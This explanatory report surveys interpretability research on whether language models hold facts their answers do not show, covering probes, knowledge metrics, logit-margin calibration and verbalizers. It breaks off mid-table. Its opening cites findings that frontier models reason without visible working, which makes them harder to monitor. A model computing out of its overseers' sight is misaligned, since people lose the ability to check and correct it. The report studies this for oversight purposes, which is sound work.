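# Whether internal knowledge in language models can be translated into human-checkable evidence

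## What would it take to turn a model's knowledge into evidence a person can check?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. When a person asks it a question, the network computes a long series of intermediate numbers before it produces any word of the answer. Those numbers can carry information that the answer leaves out, such as signs that the answer is probably wrong. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, want to turn this information into evidence that people who did not build the tool that extracts it can inspect and verify. So far, they have found it easier to extract the information than to tell when it is reliable.

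The problem has become more pressing because the reasoning that models write before answering now covers less of what they compute. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes frontier models that solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before.

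### From a question to an answer

*Lolly Willowes* is a 1926 novel by Sylvia Townsend Warner that is little known today. When a model is asked "Who wrote the novel *Lolly Willowes*?", it splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen, and each layer updates every token's list with information from the tokens before it. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation, and in a mid-sized model it holds a few thousand numbers.

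After its last layer, the model converts the activation of the last token into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. To turn the scores into probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that only three first names are possible, and that "Virginia" scores 4.0, "Sylvia" 3.2 and "Stella" 2.5. Their probabilities are about 60%, 27% and 13%. The software running the model picks one name, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole computation for the surname.

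Information can drop out along this route, and none can enter. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) puts this formally. Let *Z* be the right answer, *R* the final activation, *S* the scores of the candidate answers and *Ẑ* the candidate with the top score. Let *H*(*Z* | ·) be the uncertainty about *Z* that remains for an ideal observer who sees one of these. Since the model computes *S* from *R*, and *Ẑ* follows from *S*,

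*H*(*Z* | *R*) ≤ *H*(*Z* | *S*) ≤ *H*(*Z* | *Ẑ*).

The paper's toy case is a model that always picks the first candidate, although the second candidate's score would reveal the right answer every time. A person would need to see the scores to learn which answer is right, because the model's choice gives no information about it.

### Why one answer is weak evidence

In the example of the three first names, the model will answer "Virginia" every time if the software always takes the most probable token. If the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the model gives the correct name, "Sylvia", in 27% of runs. A person who asks once will probably conclude that the model does not know the author, but asking eight times gives a 92% chance of seeing the right name at least once. One correct answer in eight could also be a lucky guess. For this reason, Calderon, Ben-David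 and colleagues (2026) drew eight answers per question in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* and counted a question as passed only if more than half of the gradable answers were correct.

The wording of a question can also change whether a model answers correctly, even when average accuracy is stable. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares 13 models on paraphrased questions and finds that overall accuracy changes only modestly, while the share of questions that flip between right and wrong reaches more than 23%. The models often got at least one paraphrase right. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), between 15% and 30% of questions received two or more different answers on average. Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, ran 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect of phrasing. The results are compatible because those tests compared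 whole distributions of scores, where gains on some questions can offset losses on others. A person therefore can't use a stable average to tell whether a model knows a particular fact.

A wrong answer about an obscure novel such as *Lolly Willowes* is especially weak evidence that a model hasn't stored the author's name. Calderon and colleagues tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and asking for the missing name. By this measure, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. But when they asked it plain questions about the stored facts, without letting it reason first, it recalled only 63.3% of the rare ones, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

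Training also distorts a model's answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and the usual benchmarks reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If so, a model that doesn't know the answer would be expected to say "Virginia Woolf" confidently. Developers also tune models on human preferences, which favour fluent, confident and agreeable responses. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, point out that this tuning does not directly supervise the model's internal states, so the answer can come to differ from what the model has computed.

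### Reading an activation with a linear probe

The simplest tool for examining a model's internals is a linear probe, a classifier that predicts some property from the model's activations. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described the technique in 2016. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) lists related methods, including the logit lens, which applies the model's last scoring step to activations from earlier layers. It shows that these activations already resemble predictions of the next token.

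Imagine that an activation had two numbers instead of thousands. A researcher takes questions about other novels, pairs each with a right or a wrong author, runs every pair through the model and records the activation at the end. The right pairs land at (3, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 0), the wrong ones at (1, 3), (2, 4) and (0, 2). On graph paper a straight line separates the two groups, and training a probe means finding such a line. The probe computes a score

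*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

and converts it into a probability, 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ). The training procedure adjusts the weights *w* and the offset *b* until right pairs get high probabilities and wrong pairs low ones. Here *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = −1 and *b* = 0 will do, since every right pair then scores 2 and every wrong pair −2.

Now the researcher runs *Lolly Willowes* through the model with each candidate author. The pair with Sylvia Townsend Warner is at (3.5, 2), which gives a score of 1.5 and a probability of 82%. The pair with Virginia Woolf is at (2, 2.5), which gives a score of −0.5 and a probability of 38%. The probe gives Warner the higher probability even though the model answers Woolf when asked.

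Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built probes of this kind for questions about authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers. They trained one probe per layer and kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it could pick up facts from the labels and appear to find them in the model. To prevent this, they made sure no person, book or company in the test questions had appeared in the training questions.

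The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it scores a random true case above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An example from Gekhman and colleagues applies this measure to a single question. When asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Google's Gemma 2 9B gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidate list had two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model's own probabilities ranked three of these pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

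The probe's highest score in that example was 0.465, so a yes-or-no test with a cut-off at 0.5 would have rejected every answer, including the right ones. AUC measures how well a probe ranks answers and does not depend on the cut-off, so a probe with a perfect AUC can still need adjustment before its yes-or-no results are usable.

A probe's high AUC should also be compared with the score achievable from the text alone. Villuri and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether conclusions followed from premises. It answered YES in all 1,200 trials, although the correct answer was NO in half of them. They trained probes on the model's activations for 29 of 30 logical structures, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for all 30, reaching an AUC of 0.96. The AUC was between 0.50 and 0.60 through layer 4 and levelled off near 0.95 by layer 16, which suggests that the model computes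 the verdict over successive layers. But a baseline that used only word overlap scored 0.76, so roughly half of the probes' improvement over chance could be achieved without access to the activations.

### Decodable is not the same as used

A probe shows that information is decodable, meaning that a classifier can extract it from the activations, but the model may not use that information. Suppose that in the two-number example the later layers compute the answer from the second number alone. The first number still helps the probe because it differs between right and wrong pairs. Changing the first number would therefore change the probe's score but not the model's answer.

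In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) intervened in this way on Gemma 2 9B, using a probe that separates true statements from false ones. They broke the activations into thousands of component features and ranked these twice, by their weight in the probe and by how strongly they affected the model's choice between True and False. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only 11% to 14%. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that ranked high only in the probe and 1% for random features. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested on the rest, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. These results suggest that a probe's weights are only a weak guide to which features the model uses.

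How closely the results of decoding and editing agree depends on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examines whether activations encode which broader concept a narrower one falls under. In two Llama models, decoding this relation and editing it to change the model's words both worked fairly well. In Qwen3 14B, decoding often worked, but editing had little effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows that the reverse can also happen in image models that count objects. Swapping certain middle-layer activations changes the count, although probes recover little about the count from them.

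Information that the model itself ignores can still help someone who only wants to know who wrote a novel, but it cannot help predict or explain the model's behaviour.

### Detecting, translating, checking

To turn activations into evidence, a researcher has to detect that the model represents a fact, translate what it represents into a form a person can inspect, and check the result.

Detecting a model's knowledge is harder than a good AUC suggests. Gekhman and colleagues note that a classifier that spots wrong answers may be responding to the model's uncertainty. It might mark "Virginia Woolf" as doubtful even if the model has no information that the correct answer is Warner. The researchers used a more demanding test, ranking many candidate answers to the same question.

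Translation matters because a probe can only test for what the researcher thought to ask about. In the example above, somebody had to supply Warner's name before the probe could rate it. A sentence such as "the author is Sylvia Townsend Warner" would be far more useful, and some research groups now train a second language model, called a verbalizer, to describe activations in words. In this report, a reading is any output that a method produces about an activation, whether a score, a label or a sentence, and the target model is the model that the activation comes from.

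Checking a reading means finding out both whether the claim is true and whether the target model holds it. Suppose a verbalizer reads an activation from the *Lolly Willowes* question and outputs "Sylvia Townsend Warner". A library catalogue confirms that she wrote the book. But the verbalizer is also a language model, and it may have inferred from the activation only that the question concerns *Lolly Willowes*, then supplied the author from its own knowledge. In that case, the claim is true even though the target model does not hold it.

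Suppose instead that the verbalizer writes "Virginia Woolf". According to the catalogue, this is wrong, but the target model may well link Woolf to the book. It may list *Lolly Willowes* among her books when asked about her, and stop doing so when a researcher edits the activation. If so, the reading accurately describes the model's mistake. An auditor trying to find out why the model misleads its users should keep it, even though it won't help a reader who wants the author's name.

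A reader can settle the question about the world in a minute by checking the catalogue. No such reference work exists for the inside of a model, where the evidence is always indirect. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces a verbalizer for the company's Claude models, includes a case in which the verbalizer's description referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" although the text contained nothing like it. Anyone can catch that error by reading the text. Anthropic warns that claims about the model's internal reasoning could have the same fault, which would be harder to detect. Its researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and try to corroborate them with independent methods before fully trusting them.

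## Do language models hold facts that their answers do not show?

Some do, at least among the small and mid-sized open models that researchers have tested most directly. Work on this question grew out of the weaker finding that a model's activations often signal when its answer is wrong.

### Signals of a wrong answer

A model asked for the capital of Connecticut might write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Researchers training probes to predict whether such an answer was right had mostly used the last token of the answer or of the question. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained theirs on "Hartford". They call this an exact answer token, because changing it would change whether the answer is correct, whatever text follows.

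How well a probe worked depended on which token it was applied to. On trivia questions put to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe on the last generated token had an AUC of 0.71, while a probe on the exact answer token reached 0.85. The best score computed from the model's output probabilities reached 0.75. For Llama 3 8B, the probe's advantage over that kind of score was smaller, at 0.83 against 0.79. The signal was already strong right after the question, before the model had written anything, then weakened and peaked again at the exact answer. The early signal probably reflects how well the model can handle the question in general.

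Some of this signal is not specific to the model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether a model's own activations predict its correctness better than other models' activations do. On ordinary test sets they had no real advantage, presumably because models tend to fail on the same questions. On factual questions where the models disagreed, they had an advantage of about 5%. Villuri and colleagues report that when models write free-form answers, ten simple features of the visible text predict correctness at least as well as probes do.

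Probes may also respond to something other than truth. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that falsely says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The model has learned a strong association between Obama and Chicago, so it is recalling something rather than guessing blindly. To find such errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's output probabilities shifted. They counted an error as driven by a learned association if the shift exceeded the average for correct answers.

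In Llama 3 8B, probes separated correct answers from association-driven errors with an AUC of only 0.69, compared with 0.93 for other errors. Association-driven errors made up 16% of the model's errors overall and about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects. A probe that works well on obscure subjects could therefore miss many of the errors users are likely to meet.

Even a perfect error detector would not show that the model holds the right answer. Orgad and colleagues found stronger evidence by drawing 30 answers to each question and using the probe to select one. On questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but had produced the right one at least once, accuracy rose by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points. The probe added little on questions the model already mostly answered correctly.

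### A definition of hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge using this kind of comparison. They start from the idea that if a model knows a fact, it should rank every correct answer above every plausible wrong one. For example, a model that knows where the Empire State Building is should rank both "NYC" and "New York City" above "Paris".

For a given question and a given method of scoring answers, they define knowledge as

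*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer).

Suppose the candidates for the author of *Lolly Willowes* are two correct answers, "Sylvia Townsend Warner" and "S. T. Warner", and three wrong ones, "Virginia Woolf", "Stella Gibbons" and "Rebecca West". Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs, and *K* is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. One scoring method puts the full name first, then the three wrong answers, then "S. T. Warner". The full name ranks above all three wrong answers and the short form above none, so *K* is 3/6, or 0.5. Another method puts Woolf first, then both forms of Warner's name, then Gibbons and West. Each correct form ranks above two wrong answers, so *K* is 4/6, or about 0.67.

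Someone who took the top answer would be right with the first method and wrong with the second, even though the second has the higher *K*. A method scores higher on *K* if it recognises every form of the right answer, which matters when a model has to judge other people's answers. Gekhman and colleagues also use a stricter measure, *K*\*, which is 1 if all the pairs are in the right order and 0 otherwise.

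*K* resembles the AUC, but it compares only answers to the same question. This matters because a classifier can get a good AUC just by telling easy questions from hard ones. For example, suppose two questions have four candidate answers each, with three correct for the easy question and one correct for the hard one. A classifier that scores every answer to the easy question 0.9 and every answer to the hard question 0.2 has an AUC of 0.75 over the eight answers, yet it cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones within either question. Its *K* is 0 for both questions, because a tie does not count as ranking the correct answer higher.

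The definition of hidden knowledge then depends on what information a scoring method may use. External methods use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, while internal methods can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method satisfies

average *K* (internal) > highest average *K* of any external method + Δ,

where Δ is a margin large enough to rule out chance. In practice, the researchers accepted a difference if it was statistically significant at the 5% level.

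### How Gekhman and colleagues measured it

Their internal method was the linear probe, and they compared it with three external scores.

- **P(answer)** multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If a model gives "Sylvia" 27%, then "Townsend" 90% and "Warner" 95%, the product is about 0.23.
- **Length-normalised P(answer)** takes the *n*th root of that product for an answer of *n* tokens, so that long names don't lose merely by being long. In the example, the cube root is about 0.61.
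- **P(True)** comes from a separate prompt that contains the question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability that the model picks "correct" over "incorrect".

The test covered about 1,700 questions for each of three models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers asked about authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers because such facts are hard to guess and usually have one clear answer. For each question, they recorded the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token, then randomly sampled 1,000 more answers. The dataset's answer was missing from these for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it.

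A fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged whether each candidate matched the reference answer. The researchers checked 1,080 of its judgements by hand and estimated that it accepted practically all correct answers, whereas simple text matching would have missed 60% to 81% of them. It also accepted some wrong answers. About 9% of the answers it accepted for manufacturers were wrong, but the check found no such errors for record labels. One wrong judgement can flip *K*\* for a question but changes *K* less.

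The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and used only questions that the model had answered correctly. If they had taken right answers from questions the model could answer and wrong answers from questions it couldn't, the probe might have learned to recognise difficult questions. They also trained classifiers on only the words of the questions and answers. On new pairs, these classifiers scored about 50%, which is chance, while the probe scored 64%. The probe therefore wasn't relying on facts memorised from its labels or on simple cues in the wording, though 64% is a modest score for judging single answers.

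### How large is the gap?

The probe gave a higher average *K* than any of the three external scores for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap between the probe and the best external score was 40%, so if the best external score had a *K* of 0.50, the probe would have 0.70. The gap was 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, with 200 sampled answers per question, the gap was 12.5%.

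Scale alone doesn't explain these differences between models, because the larger Qwen model had about the same gap as Llama, which is a quarter of its size. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that tuning after the initial training may concentrate probability on one answer, or favour fluent answers over accurate ones, but they did not test either idea.

P(True) was the best external score throughout, and it accounts for Llama's small gap, because Llama was much better at judging a proposed answer than at giving the right answer a high probability. In the Volvo B58 example, P(True) ordered five of the eight pairs correctly. The probe ordered more pairs correctly, P(answer) fewer, and length-normalised P(answer) only two. P(True) gave the correct "Volvo Buses" and the incorrect "BMW Group" the same score of 0.98.

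### Right answers that never come up

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the reference answer to the candidates, the probe scored it above every wrong answer on 9% of all questions, or roughly one in six of those where sampling had failed. The figure fell to 7.2% when they counted only questions where no sample was correct in any wording and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

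The probe cannot have found these answers by copying the model's output preferences, because adding the reference answer never improved the average *K*\* when the researchers ranked candidates by P(answer). However, the reference answer came from a dataset and the wrong answers came from the model's own samples, so a probe could in principle respond to that difference in source.

To avoid this problem, Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, took questions that a model had failed and tested whether its middle layers could be used to distinguish the first token of the right answer from the first tokens of up to eight answers to other questions of the same type. In eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, a trained probe ranked the right token first in 27% to 31% of failures. A probe trained on randomly assigned labels did so in 10% to 15%. Activations therefore carry information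 about the right answer in some failures, but perhaps half as often as the 27% to 31% figure alone would suggest.

The decoding method also affects which failures count as having a readable answer. Ruscio and Thompson tried two other ways of decoding the same activations, and the answer was readable by all three methods in only 10% to 16% of failures. Different methods may therefore give different results on whether a model holds a particular fact, even if they report similar rates overall.

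Gekhman and colleagues also measured how much hidden knowledge could improve the answers users see. The table shows accuracy, averaged over their three main models, for different ways of choosing one answer.

| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 13.3% |
| Most probable token at every step | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0% |
| Highest P(answer) | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
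| Highest probe score, reference answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

Choosing with the probe improved on the model's default answer by a relative 12%, or 2.5 percentage points. Adding the missing reference answers would raise the relative gain to about 52%, but that further gain is not achievable in practice because someone would have to know the answers to add them.

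The last row shows that the samples contained a correct answer for 44.3% of questions. The probe picked a correct one in only about half of those cases. Some of the correct answers it missed may have been lucky guesses that the model had no basis for preferring.

A larger gap in *K* did not always come with a larger gain in accuracy. Gemma had the widest gap of the three models, at 57%, but choosing answers with the probe improved its accuracy by only 4.4% in relative terms. Llama had the narrowest gap, at 14%, and its relative improvement was 14.9%. Part of the reason may be that *K* counts every pair of right and wrong answers, including those that compare an alternative wording of the right answer with an unlikely wrong one, whereas choosing an answer depends only on which candidate ranks first.

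### From ranking an answer to producing it

All of these tests rank answers that someone or something else has supplied. Ruscio and Thompson also examined how far a model is from producing an answer that it fails to give. They edited the model's final activation so that the right answer's first token received as much support as first tokens typically do when the model succeeds. This put the right token first in 83% to 92% of failures, but the whole answer was correct in only 31% to 38%, because a model can begin with the right first name, such as "Sylvia", and still continue with the wrong surname, such as "Plath". The edit's success is not evidence that the model held the fact, because the edit requires knowing the right answer beforehand and worked both on failures where the answer had been readable and on those where it had not.

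Letting the model reason before it answers is a more practical way to draw out facts. The models in *Inside-Out* had to answer immediately with a name. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models with reasoning on and off, using the same four types of question and a harder set of factual questions. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured the share of questions with at least one correct answer. Reasoning raised this share for every model, and the advantage often grew with the number of samples. For Qwen3-32B, the least capable of the three, reasoning nearly doubled the share on the harder questions in some comparisons.

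The questions needed no step-by-step deduction, so the researchers looked for other reasons why writing more text would help. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On the four original types of question, this raised the accuracy of a single answer from 45.7% to 55.4%, which suggests that the model benefits from the extra computation alone. Real reasoning helped more, and much of its added benefit came from recalling related facts. Giving the model a short list of those facts, with reasoning switched off, recovered most of the improvement. However, reasoning that contained false facts was more likely to end in a false answer.

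These results weaken the most striking claim in *Inside-Out*. An answer that never appears in 1,000 immediate replies may appear after a few paragraphs of reasoning, although *Thinking to Recall* did not rerun the questions on which the earlier models had failed. Calderon and colleagues suggest more generally that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals. In their tests, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. They also found that models answer less reliably when a question reverses the order in which the source text presents a fact. The models still recognise the right answer just as well in a multiple-choice list, which a person can see without access to activations.

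### The limits of the comparison

The definition requires an internal method to beat every external one, but Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe with only three. They also tried asking the models to state their confidence as a number, but dropped this because it worked poorly. They describe their result as a lower bound because a better internal method than a linear probe might find more knowledge, but a better external method would shrink the gap. They also used only one wording of each question, although the definition calls for an average over paraphrases. A different wording might have brought out some of the answers that seemed hidden.

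The comparison was also uneven because the probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores had no training. Part of the probe's advantage could come from those labels. Researchers disagree about whether the model's output scores already contain the signal the probe detects.

The need for labels also limits what a probe can reveal. Gekhman and colleagues could train their probe because Wikidata, a public database, lists who wrote a book or which company made a bus. For facts that nobody has recorded, people would have to use a probe trained on other data, and Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred poorly between tasks that require different skills.

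## Are those facts hidden inside the model, or visible in its output probabilities?

Most of the information is visible in the output probabilities in the case researchers have measured most closely, but that case is a logic test, and the evidence on factual recall is less clear. Villuri and colleagues studied a small model that answered YES to all 1,200 of their logic questions. They measured how well the right verdict could be read at each stage between the activations and the answer. Most of the information about the verdict reached the model's output scores and was lost only when the model turned those scores into a word.

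### A good ranking behind a useless answer

The model, Qwen3-0.6B, has 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Half of the conclusions were invalid, each because of a single edit, such as an added negation or a swap of two people's roles. The model always answered YES, so it was right exactly half the time.

The logit margin is the difference between the model's output scores for the two possible answers:

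*m* = score(YES) − score(NO).

The model answers YES whenever *m* is above zero. The table shows invented margins for six conclusions and the answers the model would give if 2.6 were subtracted from every margin.

| Conclusion | Valid? | Margin | Answer | Margin − 2.6 | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 3.9 | YES | 1.3 | YES |
| B | Yes | 3.3 | YES | 0.7 | YES |
| C | No | 3.0 | YES | 0.4 | YES |
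| D | Yes | 2.8 | YES | 0.2 | YES |
| E | No | 2.4 | YES | −0.2 | NO |
| F | No | 2.0 | YES | −0.6 | NO |

All six margins are positive, so the model answers YES every time and gets three right. The margins still rank the conclusions well. In every pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion except D and C, the valid one has the larger margin. That is eight of nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Subtracting 2.6 from every margin raises the number of correct answers to five without changing the order or the AUC.

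The difference is also visible in the probabilities. If YES and NO are the only options, the probability of YES is 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵐ), which is 98% for conclusion A and 88% for F. The model answers YES to both, but the probabilities give a reader a reason to trust A more than F.

The real model behaved much like this example. All 1,200 margins were positive, but they were generally higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUC 0.887). Villuri and colleagues measure the problem with a threshold offset, the average margin divided by the standard deviation of the margins. The offset was 4.6 for the real model and is about 4.7 in the invented example, where the average is 2.9 and the standard deviation 0.61.

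An offset this large makes a model's answers useless, no matter how much the model knows. The researchers tested 120 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, using five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, and was no better than chance once the offset exceeded about two standard deviations. The ranking varied much less. Phi-3.5's margin AUC, for instance, stayed between 0.954 and 0.968 across its 18 combinations.

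### Repairing the answers with one number

To correct the offset, Villuri and colleagues fitted a single cut-off for the margin and, as with the probe, tested it on logical structures left out of the fitting. The best cut-off was always close to 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the cut-off worked equally well and needed no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions were valid. Anyone with access to the output scores could repeat this correction without trusting a trained probe.

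Four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4% in almost the same way. The offset dropped from 4.64 to 0.01, while the AUC of the margins rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy more, to 90.2%, about the same as a probe on the activations of the model answering without reasoning (89.8%). Reasoning therefore probably adds computation as well as moving the threshold.

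A cut-off fitted to one phrasing of the question worked only partly for another. Accuracy was 77% to 83% when the two phrasings had similar offsets, and 63% to 75% when the offsets differed by two standard deviations. No cut-off can correct the answers if the ranking itself is wrong. When the researchers replaced meaningful answer words with arbitrary letters, the margins of the larger Qwen3-4B had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, which means they ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards.

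Tuning on human preferences does not seem to cause the offset. Qwen3-0.6B without that tuning already had an offset of 2.6, whereas the 4B model, also without it, had almost none.

Misplaced thresholds occur in other tasks too. In *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026), a model labeled each candidate answer on a menu as true or false. On arithmetic questions, its scores separated true candidates from false ones with an AUC of 0.985, yet it labeled every candidate correctly on only 88 of 200 menus. This is a demanding standard, since one wrong label fails the whole menu, but the paper concludes that a misplaced threshold contributed to the errors.

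Poor answers can also have causes other than the threshold. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) measures bias as the difference between a model's accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and on those whose answer is no. Google's Gemma 3 1B had a bias of 0.745 and an accuracy of 53.7%. The 4B version had a much smaller bias of 0.192, but its accuracy was 52.9%, still little better than guessing, so the threshold was probably not its main problem.

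### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues separate three explanations for a wrong answer by comparing the answers, the margins and a probe on the same questions.

| Diagnosis | Answers | Margins | Probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Poor | Rank well | Little better than the margins | A new cut-off |
| Concealed | Poor or mediocre | Rank less well than the probe | Ranks well | Access to activations |
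| Absent | Poor | Near chance | Near chance | A more capable model, or more reasoning |

The researchers call the third case "undetected" rather than "absent" because a linear probe can miss information that a stronger method would find.

The first two diagnoses can apply to the same model, as they did to Qwen3-0.6B. Its margins had an AUC of 0.887, and the probe had an AUC of 0.964. The gap of 0.076 (computed before rounding; 95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.096) is the concealed part. Much more was lost between the margins and the answers, because the answers carried no information.

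In larger models the gap shrank to only 0.010 in Qwen3-4B and 0.008 in Qwen3-8B. This is partly a ceiling effect, because the 8B model's margins already had an AUC of 0.980, so no probe could have improved on them by more than 0.020. The probe closed about two thirds of the remaining distance to a perfect score in the smallest model and about 40% in the largest. This comparison is imprecise, since the confidence interval for the 8B gap runs from almost zero to 0.019.

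The small remainder can still correct some mistakes. Qwen3-4B answered 82 of the 1,200 questions wrongly, and a probe trained on other logical structures was right on 52 of them (63.4%). But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0% and the model's was 93.2%, which implies that the probe was wrong on about 30 questions that the model answered correctly. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's would therefore add only about 22 correct answers.

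Qwen3-8B scored 84.8% when it answered freely, less than the 4B model, because 113 of its responses contained neither YES nor NO. Applying a fitted cut-off to its margins gave 94.2%, so its verdicts were fine.

An audit that found hidden knowledge everywhere would be uninformative, so Villuri and colleagues built a second task, using mazes, in which no surface feature distinguishes wrong candidates from right ones. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On mazes of four to six steps, the margins had an AUC of 0.538, and the probe reached only 0.581 even with 1,600 trials. The researchers conclude that there was no verdict to find, which is plausible for a model this small.

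The easier mazes, with two or three steps, give weaker support to the view that outputs show nearly everything. There the margins reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This gap of 0.118 is larger than in the logic task, and the margins missed more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. Concealment may therefore matter most when a model has worked out only part of an answer.

### Reading the model or reading the text

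These diagnoses depend on the probe detecting a verdict rather than something correlated with it. Testing on unseen logical structures prevents a probe from succeeding by learning the quirks of particular forms of argument, but it could still be relying on how odd some conclusions sound on their own.

Villuri and colleagues checked for this by removing the premises before running the text through the model. Validity can't be judged without premises, so a probe that detected only validity should fall to chance. Theirs fell only from 0.962 to 0.817, and to 0.828 when they substituted another question's premises. Much of the apparent validity signal therefore reflected how plausible the conclusion was.

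How much the premises helped the probe depended on the kind of error. For conclusions with an added negation, the probe scored 0.933 without premises, so these cases are weak evidence of reasoning. Swapped roles are a better test because the broken conclusion is a normal sentence made of the same words, as when "Anna taught Ben" becomes "Ben taught Anna". For these, the probe scored 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them. That improvement is the study's best evidence that the model had computed whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

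When the models wrote their own conclusions instead of judging supplied ones, probes predicted correctness slightly less well than ten features of the visible answer, including its length, format and completeness. The probes had an AUC of 0.856 and the features 0.870. The researchers had used keyword overlap to decide which answers were correct. When they had two frontier language models grade the answers instead, the share counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. With these stricter labels, the features reached an AUC of 0.947 for the 4B model, compared with 0.818 for the probes.

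The reason was that the models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which anyone could spot. The keyword labels had made the probes look better than they were, because a label based on the words of an answer can be predicted from anything that encodes those words. Even before the models began to write, four measures of a question's difficulty, including its number of premises, predicted success on new structures better than any probe did.

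*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove such surface cues from factual questions. The researchers added the word "True" or "False" after each model-written answer and trained probes to predict whether the added word was correct. For example, the wrong answer "Virginia Woolf" for the author of *Lolly Willowes* would appear once with "True", a mismatch, and once with "False", a match, so neither the answer nor the added word reveals the label on its own. In three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, non-linear probes still reached an AUC of 0.69 to 0.76 on trivia questions.

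This design doesn't block every shortcut. If long answers are usually wrong, for example, then a long answer followed by "False" is usually a match and one followed by "True" is usually a mismatch. A classifier that combines length with the added word can therefore beat chance without any information about truth. The non-linear probes that did best are well suited to learning such combinations. Bhandari and colleagues also compared their probes only with other probes, so it is unclear how much of the signal the output probabilities would have supplied.

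### What activations add to a strong baseline

Probes gain an advantage from training on labels. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, removed this advantage by using the same labels to train an error predictor on everything available outside the model: the prompt, the answer, its length and format, the token probabilities, and how well repeated answers agreed. They then added a probe's predictions and measured the improvement.

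They tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on answering multiple-choice cybersecurity questions and on recalling the catalogue numbers of known attack techniques and software weaknesses. The table compares their results with those of three other papers, introduced below. Each figure is an AUC, and the last column gives the results of combining both sources of information.

| Study and task | Without activations | Activations alone | Both |
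|---|---|---|---|
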